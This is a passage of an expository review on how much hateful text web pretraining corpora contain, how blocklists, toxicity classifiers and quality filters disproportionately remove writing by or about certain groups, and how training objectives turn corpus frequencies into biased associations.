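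Luccioni and Viviano then tried a common quality filter based on perplexity, which measures how badly a small language model trained on text such as Wikipedia predicts a page's words. The filter worked well against pornography. Three or more sexual terms appeared in 0.42% of pages in the third with the lowest perplexity, compared with 3.11% in the third with the highest. But it hardly worked against hateful text. DELIMIT flagged 5.77% of pages in the lowest third and 5.66% in the highest, presumably because a well-written racist essay has much the same vocabulary and grammar as any other essay.

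None of these detectors distinguishes a page that attacks Muslims from one that reports an attack on a mosque. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) built their audit, *Towards Safer Pretraining*, around this distinction. They had GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, sort a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, following detailed written instructions. A page counted as toxic if it promoted a harm and as topical if it discussed one neutrally, as a history of riots would. The instructions covered five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as medical misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-harm.

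| Corpus | Pages promoting hate or violence | Pages discussing hate or violence | Toxic pages of every kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% |

Hateful text is a small part of the toxic text. More than half of Common Crawl's toxic pages are sexual, and the largest group of toxic pages in FineWeb concerns self-harm, which includes extreme dieting. Pages that discuss hate or violence outnumber pages that promote them by about six to one in Common Crawl and twelve to one in FineWeb. A detector that can't distinguish the two kinds of page will therefore mostly flag journalism, history and campaigning.

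The filters behind C4 roughly halved the overall share of toxic text but did not visibly reduce the share of hateful text, which is slightly higher in both filtered corpora than in the raw archive. The most likely reason is that the filters drop shopping pages and keep more news and commentary, where both hate and discussion of hate occur. Even at a rate of 0.2%, the roughly 900 million English pages in a recent crawl would include 1.8 million that promote hate or violence.

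All these audits score pages and add up the results. *Going over FineWeb with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) instead describes a searchable index of 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb2, as filtered by the Swiss AI project for its own model. The index covers all the project's text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. Users can find every page containing a given phrase, usually within a second. A random 1% sample would give a good estimate of a common problem but could easily miss a small cluster of extremist sites.

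Searches of the index used slurs and insults from Weaponized Words, an online dictionary. An exact search for a German term returned about 5,300 pages on average, and one for a French term about 4,500. These per-term counts can't be converted into a share of hateful pages unless someone reads the pages. The search software also stops counting at 10,000 hits by default, so the averages may be too low.

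A page can contain an offensive term without being hateful, so it is important to read the search results. The top results for a rude German phrase meaning "shut your mouth" include a translation site and a souvenir mug from a rock band's shop. In a separate index of English text, a search for "transtrender", an insult for people accused of pretending to be transgender, returned an article urging people not to use the word and the website of an investment firm called Transtrend.

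### Does the hateful share grow with the dataset?

If developers take the best pages first, they should add worse pages each time they enlarge a corpus. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in two datasets drawn from Common Crawl that developers use to train image generators. LAION-400M has about 400 million captioned images, and LAION-2B-en has over two billion with English captions. The captions are alt-text, the short descriptions that site owners attach to images, so the result may not carry over to whole pages.

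The researchers sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger and ran them through pysentimiento, an open detector trained to recognise misogyny and racism. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 0.298% of captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger, a relative increase of about 15%, or roughly five more captions in every 10,000. The study's summary gives a more cautious figure of "nearly 12%", which compares the top of the error range for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the range for the larger.

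The increase is too large to be a sampling accident, but the dataset's growth may not have caused it. Birhane and colleagues point out that LAION's makers also loosened their filter between the two datasets, lowering the required match between image and caption from 0.30 to 0.28. A comparison of two datasets can't separate the effect of the looser filter from the effect of growth. Birhane and colleagues also used only one detector and recommended that others repeat the test with different ones.

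The number of hateful captions rose from about 1.2 million to roughly 8 million, nearly all because the dataset was bigger. Their share rose much less. Hateful captions were also concentrated around pornography. Among images that LAION's classifier marked as unsafe, pysentimiento scored 6.25% of captions as hateful, compared with 0.24% among the rest.

### Why the estimates differ

Detectors disagree even when researchers apply them to the same corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured toxic language in ten corpora with a classifier and a list of toxic terms. The classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus, and the list flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%. Document length explains some of the variation, because a 50-page forum thread is more likely to contain a slur than a product description is. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes that developers publish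 a standard "data safety report card" with each corpus. The card would give the number of harmful phrases per million tokens, which would remove the effect of document length.

A less obvious problem is that hateful pages are rare. Suppose that 1% of pages are hateful, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 pages, 100 are hateful, and the detector flags 90 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct, although most people would call this a good detector. In general, if a share *p* of pages is hateful, the detector catches a fraction *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction *a* of the others, then:

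share of flags that are correct = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

A researcher who counted every flagged page as hateful would report 5.85%, almost six times the true figure. Anyone who knows the error rates can calculate the true share, as Visokay and colleagues did for machine-written text, but the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. In this example, assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5% would give a hateful share of 2.2%, and assuming 5.5% would give 0.4%. Luccioni and Viviano's figures of 4% to 6% are therefore compatible with a true share well below 1%.

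Mendu and colleagues tested their method on 491 pages that two experts had labelled, 43 of which promoted hate or violence. It caught about 26 of the 43 (61%) and wrongly flagged about 10 of the other 448 (2%), so 73% of its flags were correct. On the million-page samples, it flagged only 0.2% to 0.3% of all pages, so the false-alarm rate there must have been much lower than 2%. The test pages were deliberately full of difficult cases, whereas most web pages cover ordinary topics. The lower false-alarm rate supports the low estimate of hateful text, but the share of correct flags in those samples is still unknown.

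Having people label the text avoids most of these problems, but it is expensive. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as common, depending on the language or country.

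They then ran existing detectors on the same tweets and scored them by average precision, which summarises how many flags are correct across all possible thresholds. The detectors averaged 87.2% on specially written test sentences, 40% on the datasets researchers normally use and 9.4% on the random tweets. The detectors in the corpus audits were mostly trained on social media, so they are unlikely to do better on web pages than on tweets.

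Developers nonetheless rely on such scores to clean their data. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an openly documented multilingual model, reports training a toxicity classifier for each filtered language and deleting the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, regardless of how much hate the data contained. If hateful pages make up 1% of the text or less, at least four fifths of the deleted documents aren't hateful, though some will be violent or abusive in other ways.

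### Whom the hate targets

The corpus audits provide much less information about whom hateful text targets than about how much of it there is. They sort pages by type of harm or by score, and none of the audits above gives separate counts for pages that attack women, Jews or disabled people. The best evidence on targets comes from the labelled tweets, for which annotators recorded the group each hateful post attacked.

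Political, racial and gender groups were the most common targets overall, but the mix varied widely by place. In India, 1.7% of tweets were hateful, the highest share in the study, and 41% of the hateful ones attacked a religion, mostly Islam. In Kenya, 0.2% were hateful, and the sample contained no religious hate. Attacks on people for their caste appeared only in India.

As much as 66% of hateful German-language tweets attacked people for their politics, for example by calling the Greens vermin. Whether these count as hate speech depends on the definition. Without them, the German rate would fall from 1.0% to about 0.3%, which is another reason totals from different studies are hard to compare.

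A web corpus probably has a different mix of targets than Twitter, since it contains far more pornography and fewer quarrels between strangers. Luccioni and Viviano found that many flagged pages combined sex with violence against ethnic groups, which suggests that women of colour are a frequent target in Common Crawl, but none of these studies counted how often they are targeted.

### Text about a group and text by it

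A corpus can contain a lot of text about a group but very little by its members, such as many jokes about forgetful pensioners but few blogs by retired people. Toxicity scores do not distinguish between these two kinds of text. Gehman and colleagues warn that detectors tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, as in "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. Some of the text that an audit reports as hate was therefore written by members of the groups that hate usually targets.

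In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. For example, the "habitual be" in "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. They identified such text with a classifier trained on tweets, which was also used in an earlier audit of C4.

The classifier labelled about 63,000 of the 968 million documents in the RedPajama corpus, or 0.007%, as African American Language. The share was 0.03% in FineWeb, 0.07% in C4 and 0.12% in Dolma. It was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a subset chosen for educational value. By these estimates, FineWeb contains about ten times as many pages promoting hate or violence as pages in African American Language. But the hateful pages attack many groups, and many Black Americans write online in standard English, which this method can't identify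 as theirs.

Even these small shares are probably too high. Three native speakers of African American Language read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had picked out. They found features of the language in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of rappers. Hate detectors have the same difficulty, because when a kind of text is very rare, most of the texts a classifier flags are not of that kind.

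The readers also judged whether the texts that did contain features of the language were authentic. They thought 51% of those in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of that 51% didn't seem to come from a person, and others were social media posts by companies imitating Black slang to sell things. Song lyrics are also common. About 12% of the documents the classifier picked out shared at least one run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which aren't a good guide to how people talk.

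The readers judged 28.9% of these texts inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24.5% likely to reinforce a stereotype. Both figures are unreliable because agreement between the readers was poor. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.188 for appropriateness and −0.021 for stereotypes, compared with 0.619 for whether a native speaker had written the text. "Inappropriate" is also a broader category than "hateful", and one of the examples is a joke containing a misspelt swear word.

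Filters further reduce the amount of African American Language in the corpora. C4's blocklist removed 37% of the documents that the classifier had labeled as African American Language, but only about 8% of all documents. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, which score pages for language, toxicity or quality. They compared 235,490 documents labeled as African American Language with an equal number in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to keep the mainstream documents.

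That result needs some caution because the test used documents with a probability of at least 0.8 of containing the language, and in C4 the native speakers had found it in less than a third of such texts. If the new sample was similar, it was mostly keyword lists and the like, which a quality filter ought to remove. In a further test on genuine sources, most of the filters preferred transcripts of conversations to song lyrics and tweets. This is encouraging for everyday speech, but the web has few such transcripts for a filter to keep.

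### Groups and languages that the audits barely cover

A detector can find only the kinds of hate its makers had examples of. Pysentimiento detects misogyny and racism, so it may well miss a caption that mocks someone in a wheelchair. In the study of tweets, hate based on age, disability, caste or social class turned up so rarely that the researchers grouped it under "other". Such hate may be rarer than racism, or it may take forms that annotators and word lists miss, such as the pity and condescension that older and disabled people often describe.

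*From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 hate-speech datasets in eight widely spoken languages and found 29 in English, 12 in Arabic and 3 in Indonesian. The English share fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% by 2023. Most of the English tweets with a traceable origin came from the United States and Britain. Origin matters because the same word can be an insult in one country and harmless in another. "Paki" is a racial slur in Britain but an ordinary abbreviation in Pakistan, so a detector trained on British tweets would probably flag Pakistanis writing about themselves.

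The corpus audits cover only a few European languages. Gehman, Mendu, Birhane and their colleagues studied English text, and the Swiss index adds German, French, Italian and a very small collection in Swiss German. These studies provide no estimate for Tamil, Amharic or Tagalog, and running an English detector on translated pages would add translation errors to the detector's own. On the labelled tweets, the best detector for each language averaged 23.1% precision across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, all of which have far more text than Amharic. Reliable labels take a long time to produce because hate is rare. In Indonesian, three people each read 20,000 tweets and found about 60 hateful ones.

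## What do corpus filters remove, and whose writing goes with it?

Hateful pages are rare and detectors are poor at finding them, so most of what a harm filter deletes isn't hateful. Much of it is pornography or junk, but filters also delete discussions of same-sex marriage, medical information and the websites of quilters and home inspectors, while keeping more of the web's news, science and writing about software. The main studies of English text largely agree on whose writing is removed, but much less on how much of it, and some of the most striking percentages come from samples that can be misleading.

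### How three kinds of filter decide

A blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word, whatever the word means in context. C4's list was originally made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, where losing a harmless suggestion does almost no harm. The list includes "sex" and "porn", so it removes a clinic's page on safe sex for gay men along with pornography.

A filter that deletes any page containing a listed word is most likely to delete long pages. If each word of a harmless text has a chance *q* of being on the list, the chance of losing a text of *n* words is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, a 400-word post has a 4% chance of deletion and a 5,000-word oral history has a 39% chance.

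A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and it gives weight to words that are more common in the toxic ones. Abusive commenters mention gay people to insult them, so the word "gay" becomes evidence of toxicity. If 10% of the labelled comments are toxic and the word is five times as common in those as in the rest, its presence raises the odds that a comment is toxic from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 36%. A second word with the same ratio, such as "queer", raises the odds to 25:9, or 74%. The comment then exceeds a threshold of 0.5 even though it contains no insult. Larger classifiers also consider context, but a program that scores billions of pages must be small and fast. Dolma's filter simply adds up evidence from single words and short phrases.

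A quality classifier learns to tell the developers' reference text from a sample of ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier would assign to a page *x*:

score(*x*) = *p*ref(*x*) ÷ (*p*ref(*x*) + *p*web(*x*))

Here *p*ref(*x*) is the probability of such a page in the reference set and *p*web(*x*) is its probability in the web sample. Suppose pages like a quilting blog turn up 3 times per million in the reference set and 9 times per million on the web. The blog scores 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 0.25. If pages like a court report turn up 6 times per million in the reference set and 2 times per million on the web, the report scores 6 ÷ (6 + 2), or 0.75. The formula doesn't measure accuracy, usefulness or hatred. The blog scores low because people write many such blogs and the reference set contains few.

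Developers then rank the pages and keep a fixed share. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) keeps the top 10% in each language. The choice of reference text therefore strongly affects which pages remain. Reference texts have changed since GPT-3, whose developers used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. The reference set in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) includes exam questions, instructions with model answers and about 75,000 conversations between people and GPT-4, none of which resemble a personal essay.

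### What C4's blocklist removed

Bender and colleagues had inferred the blocklist's harm from the words on it. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured its effect by building C4 with and without the list. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, as one would expect, since a single listed word is enough to delete a page and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

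To find out what the deleted documents were about, the researchers randomly sampled 100,000 and used software to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

Dodge and colleagues then searched for 22 patterns that match identity terms, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "Caucasian". For each term they calculated its pointwise mutual information with deletion:

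PMI = log [ *P*(term and deletion) ÷ (*P*(term) × *P*(deletion)) ]

A term's value is zero if the list deletes pages containing it at the average rate, and rises as the list deletes more of them. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest values, well above terms for race and ethnicity. "Heterosexual" was among them, which suggests that the list deletes pages that discuss sexuality in general. The filtering still affects gay and lesbian people more, because someone writing about a straight couple's wedding has no reason to use the word "heterosexual".

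The researchers read a sample of 50 documents that the blocklist had deleted and that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" ones and 36% of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. With so few documents, either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points, but most deletions of pages with these words were probably defensible. The blocklist still removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay life.

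The same study estimated the loss by dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places they came from. The blocklist removed 42% of documents that the model labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English and 7.2% for other varieties. These figures are probably less reliable than those for identity terms, because native speakers later found that most of the C4 texts a model of this kind labels as African American English are not in that dialect. If many of the mislabelled texts are lists of search terms, some of them pornographic, the 42% is a poor measure of how often the blocklist removes Black Americans' writing.

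The blocklist also affected the vocabulary of the T5 model. Google built that vocabulary from the cleaned English text, so it has no entry for "sex", and T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

The text left after removing offensive words still portrays some groups more favorably than others. Dodge and colleagues asked UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further to answer questions, 294,000 questions. Each question named people of two ethnicities and asked, for example, which of two women was a bad driver, without giving any grounds for an answer. Of the 15 ethnicities, "Jewish" was among those the model linked most often with good qualities, and "Arab" was among those it linked most often with bad ones.

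C4 contains a similar difference. Of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2% are positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap is 7.5 percentage points overall, 4.5 in *New York Times* articles, and zero in Al Jazeera articles. Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that the text causes the model's answers. These word counts also can't separate prejudice from subject matter, because a neutral report of a war in an Arab country contains many negative words. A blocklist could not close such a gap, because the negative words are ordinary ones like "killed" and "crisis".

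### School newspapers and personal websites

American high school newspapers are a good test of a quality filter because students write them for much the same purpose at schools that differ in size and wealth. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter used for GPT-3 on articles from schools across the country. The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a larger school or from an urban, wealthier or better-educated ZIP code. Its ratings did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

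In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They used software to identify each site's main topic and country, whether an individual or an organisation ran it, and the roles that individuals gave themselves, such as "florist" or "mother". They then scored one other page from each site, chosen at random, with ten filters that developers had used, including four quality classifiers with different reference texts.

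The researchers simulated two policies: keeping only the 10% of pages with the highest scores, or deleting only the 10% with the lowest. If a filter's scores were unrelated to people's occupations, it would keep about 10% of the pages in every occupation under the first policy and delete about 10% under the second.

| Reference text | Roles kept most often under the strict policy | Roles deleted most often under the lenient policy |
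|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (as for GPT-3) | Correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | Home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |
| Reddit-linked pages (as for the Pile) | Game developer 43%, game designer 39% | Home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites (as for LLaMA) | Correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | Quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
| Wikipedia | Laureate 35%, soprano 33% | Wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |

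The results follow the reference text closely. Reddit's users link to pages about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles on opera singers. In a statistical model with several factors, topic usually had a stronger effect on the quality scores than region or type of site. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was small. A home inspector's page may deserve a low score if it is one of thousands that advertise the same service in the same words.

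Nearly every filter removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals', even among sites on the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay for editing. DeepMind's set of simple rules, for example, deleted 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages are shorter and more repetitive, and they contain fewer everyday words such as "the" and "that".

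Region made the most difference in filters that check whether a page is in English. CLD2, the detector behind Common Crawl's language counts, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Part of the difference arises because many Asian sites are manufacturers' listings of products and specifications, but Asian sites still scored lowest on every language detector after the researchers controlled for topic. Detectors mistake English text full of Asian names for another language, and they give lower scores to pages that mix languages. A Taiwanese engineer who writes each paragraph in English and then in Chinese could lose both versions. C4 used an especially strict threshold, requiring 99% certainty that a page was in English. Quality scores, by contrast, had no clear relationship with a country's wealth.

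Newer filters use a language model's ratings in place of the reference text. *QuRating* (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare pieces of text by writing style, facts, educational value and required expertise, trained a smaller model on those comparisons, and applied it to the AboutMe websites. Selecting a tenth of the pages by required expertise kept 22% of those by postdoctoral fellows, but 6% of those by quilters and 6% of those by women who called themselves "mommy". Selecting by educational value kept only 6% to 7% of the pages by bands, DJs and drummers. Differences between regions were small.

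Such filters partly reward style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of encyclopaedia articles, instructing it to preserve the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which runs from 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three such classifiers, 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages passed a common cutoff of 3 although the originals had scored 2 or less. The rewriting may also have clarified muddled text, so style may not explain the whole rise. But a chatty explanation of beekeeping is likely to score lower than one that gives the same facts in the style of Wikipedia.

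### Who is named in the deleted sentences

AboutMe leaves out gender and race because few people state them on such pages. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) looked instead at whom the text mentions. They drew five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl, linked the people named in them to Wikidata entries, and ran seven filters. An average sample contained 128,025 mentions of people, of which 21.5% were of women.

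| Filter | Western men | Western women | Other men | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as reference | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The figures are the share of mentions each filter removed, and "other" covers people from formerly colonised countries and ethnic minorities with roots in them. The harm filters removed mentions of women at up to three times the rate of mentions of men, and Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically worsen women's under-representation. But the effect on the overall balance is slight. By these figures, the blocklist lowers women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the quality classifier based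 on Reddit-linked pages raises it to 24.7%.

Filters that delete text for matching a word list can be crude. The most common match for C4's blocklist was "dick", presumably often as someone's name. The second most common match for a list of hate terms drawn from Hatebase was "married to".

Quality filters cannot replace harm filters. The Wikipedia-based quality classifier kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The Reddit-based one kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the flagged ones. Both therefore increased the share of flagged sentences in the text.

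### An audit of filters and guardrails

Developers can suppress text about a group by filtering it out before training, and again by adding guardrails to the finished chatbot. Guardrails are separate models that check what users type and what the chatbot answers. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares four filters with three guardrails on the same text.

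They started with 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and picked out sentences that mention gender or national origin, either through a descriptive term or the name of someone listed in Wikidata. The filters were C4's blocklist, the Hatebase list, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a neural model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge. The table leaves out HateBERT because it flagged less than 1% of the sentences about any group.

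| Sentences mentioning | C4's blocklist | Hatebase list | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
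| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The blocklist and all three guardrails flagged transgender people more than cisgender people, and women more than men, but the Hatebase list and Dolma's classifier did not flag transgender people more often. The results therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that every system over-flags marginalised groups.

Stranisci and colleagues describe these percentages as rates within a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they also don't show how likely a filter is to delete a mention of a transgender person. Suppose the blocklist flags 2% of all sentences about each group, and the other filters flag a further 2% of sentences about cisgender people but only 0.6% of those about transgender people. Among the flagged sentences, the blocklist would account for 50% of the cisgender ones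 and 77% of the transgender ones, almost exactly the published figures, even though it flagged both groups at the same rate. The published figures also don't quite fit the description. If every sentence has at least one flag, the four filters' rates must add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to only 77%.

The guardrails' results have a related problem. Judging by blocklist matches, more of the set's sentences that mention transgender people contain a sexual word. Guardrails are built to flag sexual content, so they would flag more of these sentences even if identity had no effect. Counting flags across all mentions, and comparing sentences with similar vocabulary, would separate the effect of identity from that of sexual vocabulary. Until someone does that, the finding on sexual orientation by Dodge and colleagues, who compared whole corpora, is the better evidence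 that C4's blocklist harms sexual minorities more than other people.

The blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America, probably for the more mundane reason that pornographic sites often advertise by nationality. The region includes Mexico in the United Nations scheme that the audit used, and many of the flagged sentences may well be near-copies of the same advertisements.

To find harmful text that the filters had missed, the audit also checked 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents. Each guardrail marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. Many of these concerned privacy, copyright or politics, which the filters weren't meant to catch. But MD-Judge put 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups, which three of the four filters are supposed to cover. Hate without slurs easily gets past word lists, which also don't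 cover every group equally. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, found that Twitch's blocklists worked much better for some targets of hate than for others.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. The students also kept sentences because they expressed a political view, represented a group or gave first-hand testimony. The evidence on hate that the filters missed consists of guardrail verdicts, so the students' disagreement with the guardrails weakens it.

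The 88.5% is not a general error rate for filters, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. Clear cases of hate were therefore probably scarcer than in a random sample. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, a kappa of only 0.46, and they can't represent all the groups concerned. They also judged single sentences, while many filters delete whole pages, and a harmless sentence may come from a vile page or a shocking one from a quotation in a history book. The audit covers only English and a handful of systems, and it includes no quality filters, which remove the most text.

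### What filters are good for, and how they could remove less

Without filters, a model would train mostly on low-quality text. The snapshot behind C4 contained 1.4 trillion tokens of English text before cleaning. Rules unrelated to offensive words, such as those against placeholder text and lines without final punctuation, reduced it to 198 billion. Quality classifiers also improve results on standard tests, and *QuRating* reports that choosing text for educational value helped about as much as training on 50% more randomly chosen text.

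Harm filters are easier to defend than the number of deleted mentions suggests. If 31% of the documents that C4's blocklist removed were largely sexual, the list kept out about nine million such documents, or 2.4% of what the corpus would otherwise have contained. Among Western women named in sentences that harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. The students in the audit also found many sentences worth removing, including 41 that advertised sex workers as commodities and 32 that did something similar with race. Without such text, a corpus mentions women less often but may well portray them better. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some people would rather not have their writing in a training set at all.

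Narrower rules could keep much of this benefit while removing less harmless writing. If the blocklist required three occurrences of listed words instead of one, the 5,000-word oral history's risk of deletion would fall from 39% to about 1.4%, while a pornographic page with dozens of such words would still be removed. The actual drop in risk would be smaller, because harmless pages often repeat a listed word, as an article on sex education must. Dodge and colleagues go further and advise against using blocklists at all. Checking the language of each paragraph separately would save the English half of a bilingual page.

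Quality filters can also sample pages at random, with better odds for higher-rated pages, rather than keep only the top-rated ones. *QuRating* does this. At its weakest setting, a page rated one standard deviation above average is about 1.6 times as likely to be selected as an average page. Keeping only the top-rated pages made the differences between occupations, topics and regions far larger than sampling did.

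Developers could also choose the mix of subjects explicitly. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as news or tutorials, and adjusted the amount of each to improve test results. This worked about as well as FineWeb-Edu's quality filter, which changes the mix without anyone choosing the new proportions. A developer who sets the proportions by hand can see when pages about crafts or local music would nearly disappear, and restore some of them.

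Outsiders cannot examine these choices unless developers publish what they removed. Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting where a corpus came from, what it contains and what the filters took out, and they released C4 in three versions so that others could check. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues also propose recording how often each word list flags text about different groups. However, Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that most developers stopped releasing their filters or describing them in any detail after a period of openness around 2021. In the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, for example, they found no mention of any method for filtering harmful text before training.

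## How does a model turn uneven text into biased associations?

Pretraining makes a model better at predicting text. Where writers usually call nurses "she", a model that expects "she" predicts better. Successful training therefore produces biased associations along with knowledge of grammar and geography, even though no developer tells the model to link nurses with women or old people with confusion.

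### The training objective

Pretraining scores each prediction with a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability, *q*, that the model gave to the token the author actually wrote:

loss = −log₂ *q*(actual next token)

A token's loss is one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if the model gave it 1/8. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus.

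Suppose the words "The nurse said that" appear many times in a corpus, followed by "she" in 80% of cases and "he" in 20%. If the model gives "she" a probability of *q* and "he" the rest, its average loss is:

−0.8 log₂ *q* − 0.2 log₂(1 − *q*)

An even split costs 1 bit on average. Giving "she" 95% costs 0.92 bits, because each "he" then becomes very expensive. The lowest possible loss is 0.72 bits, and the model reaches it only when *q* is 0.8, exactly the frequency in the corpus. The same is true for any number of possible tokens. If *p* stands for the frequencies in the corpus, then:

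average loss = H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

H(*p*) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies, and it is zero only when they match. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal chances would have a higher loss, and further training would push it back towards 80/20, whatever the proportion of women among real nurses.

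No model matches the frequencies in its training text perfectly. Most passages of more than a few words occur only once in a corpus, so the model has to estimate what comes next from similar passages, such as other sentences about nurses or midwives. Generalising this way makes models useful, but it also lets them reproduce a stereotype in a sentence that nobody has written before.

### Measuring an association in text

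To compare a model with its corpus, researchers need to measure how strongly two words are associated in the corpus. Raw counts of how often words occur together are misleading because common words appear near most other words. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Dodge and colleagues used to link identity terms with deletion, corrects for this. It divides how often two words occur together by how often they would by chance, then takes the logarithm of the result. The logarithm here is base 2, so the score is in bits.

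Suppose that in a million sentences, "nurse" appears in 1,000, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 200,000. If the words were unrelated, "nurse" and "she" would appear together in about 100 sentences. If they appear together in 400, four times as many, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 4, or +2 bits. "Nurse" and "he" would appear together in about 200 sentences by chance. If they appear together in only 100, their PMI is log₂ ½, or −1 bit.

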